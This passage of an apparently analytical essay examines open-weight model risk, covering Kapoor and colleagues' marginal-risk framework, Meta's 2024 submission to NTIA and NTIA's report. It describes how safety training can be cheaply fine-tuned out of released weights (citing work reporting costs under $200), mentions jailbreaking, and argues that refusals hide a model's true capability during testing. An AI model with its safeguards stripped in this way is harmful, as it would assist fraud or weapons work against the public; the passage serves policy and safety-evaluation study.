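Kapoor and colleagues list greater customisability among the features that set open models apart, and they say it lets users fine-tune away a developer's safety work. Their framework doesn't tell developers to test the released version, but an estimate of what an open release adds should include that feature. This means comparing a model stripped of its safety training with what people could already use before the release. They also say that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but that it is insufficient by itself to show that open models increase the risk. The same standard applies to studies that suggest the added risk is low. If a developer tests a model that can refuse and doesn't count the refusals, the result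 isn't enough to show this.

They acknowledge that their method does not weigh risks against the benefits of a release, and that it covers only threats somebody has already thought of. A developer could complete all six steps and still not know whether to publish the weights.

In March 2024 Meta (2024) made the marginal-risk argument in its comments for NTIA's report, citing Kapoor and colleagues. Its main example was phishing. Meta argued that criminals don't need language models to write phishing emails, and that the harm comes only when someone acts on one, so better login security is a more useful response than restricting models. NTIA, however, thought that help with phishing and similar deception might be the most significant added cyber risk from open weights in the near term, though it called the overall cyber risk unclear.

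### A willing model can still be weak

A model that complies with every request is not much of a threat if it lacks the capability to help with serious harm. This is probably the best defence of Meta's early releases, since nobody had shown that Llama 2 would help anyone build a weapon once its safety training was removed, and Llama 3.1 seemed unable to hack autonomously.

Meta could have made the defence much stronger by testing a model that didn't refuse and reporting that it performed poorly. When a model refuses, a tester can't tell whether it has the expertise to answer.

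How weak a model is also depends on the task. A model that knows too little virology to help someone make a pathogen may still write a convincing scam message that poses as a stranded relative. Scams and harassment mostly require the same abilities that make a chatbot useful, so a finding that a model is weak in biology is not evidence that it poses little risk of fraud.

### Meta's submission and NTIA's advice in 2024

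Meta wrote its submission to argue against restrictions, but several statements in it support testing altered models. Meta conceded that a determined and well-resourced group could overcome any technical method it knew of for regaining control of published weights. It said it therefore concentrated on assessing models and reducing risks before release, and on learning from outside developers afterwards. Since what outsiders learn can improve only later models, Meta must rely mostly on the tests before release.

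Meta also acknowledged that "a sophisticated and resourced developer may remove safety guardrails." That description was too narrow, since Lermen and colleagues had removed such guardrails cheaply five months earlier. To support its statement, Meta cited press articles about jailbreaking, which does not change a model's weights.

Elsewhere, Meta argued that the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to its risk, partly because smaller fine-tuned models could also be dangerous. Its own 2026 framework still uses a computing threshold as one way to decide which models it covers. Meta also wrote that testers imitating determined state attackers need access to the weights, since such attackers are likely to have them. It said developers of closed models should plan for bad actors getting their weights too, because closed models can leak. If that is right, every developer has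 a reason to test what its model can do without refusals, and a company that intends to publish the weights has the strongest reason.

Meta asked the government to restrict open models as little as possible and said it was too early to require particular safety measurements while experts still disagreed about them. It argued mainly that open models let outsiders find faults, give small firms and researchers cheaper access, and give America influence over the models that the rest of the world builds on.

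NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1. Its view of safeguards was close to the researchers' findings. It wrote that people can fine-tune the safeguards out of an open model and share the result freely, "ultimately limiting the value of mitigation techniques". The *Public Safety* chapter cites the BadLlama paper by Gade and colleagues for the cost of removing safeguards, which was under $200. The chapter also notes that companies hosting a model can check customers' fine-tuning data or mix safety examples into it, but NTIA did not consider these methods reliable for open weights.

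NTIA still advised against restricting open weights "at this time". It had found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. Restrictions might keep dangerous models from some attackers, but they would also hamper safety research, and they would achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds agreed in advance and act if the risks grew. It admitted that the government still lacked the capacity to do this for many of the risks.

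These two conclusions can both be true, because safeguards can be easy to remove from a model that adds little danger. But the second is not an endorsement of Meta's way of testing. NTIA based its findings largely on 332 public comments it requested in February, before Llama 3.1 existed. In the accompanying fact sheet, NTIA (2024) limited its advice to systems available at the time, so the advice doesn't cover the models Meta released in 2025 and 2026.

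NTIA also noted that most research on what these models can do uses models that developers have already released, so the evidence for restricting one might arrive only after people had downloaded it. It recommended, among other things, that the government decide which models should be tested before their weights become widely available, and that the results be made public as far as possible.
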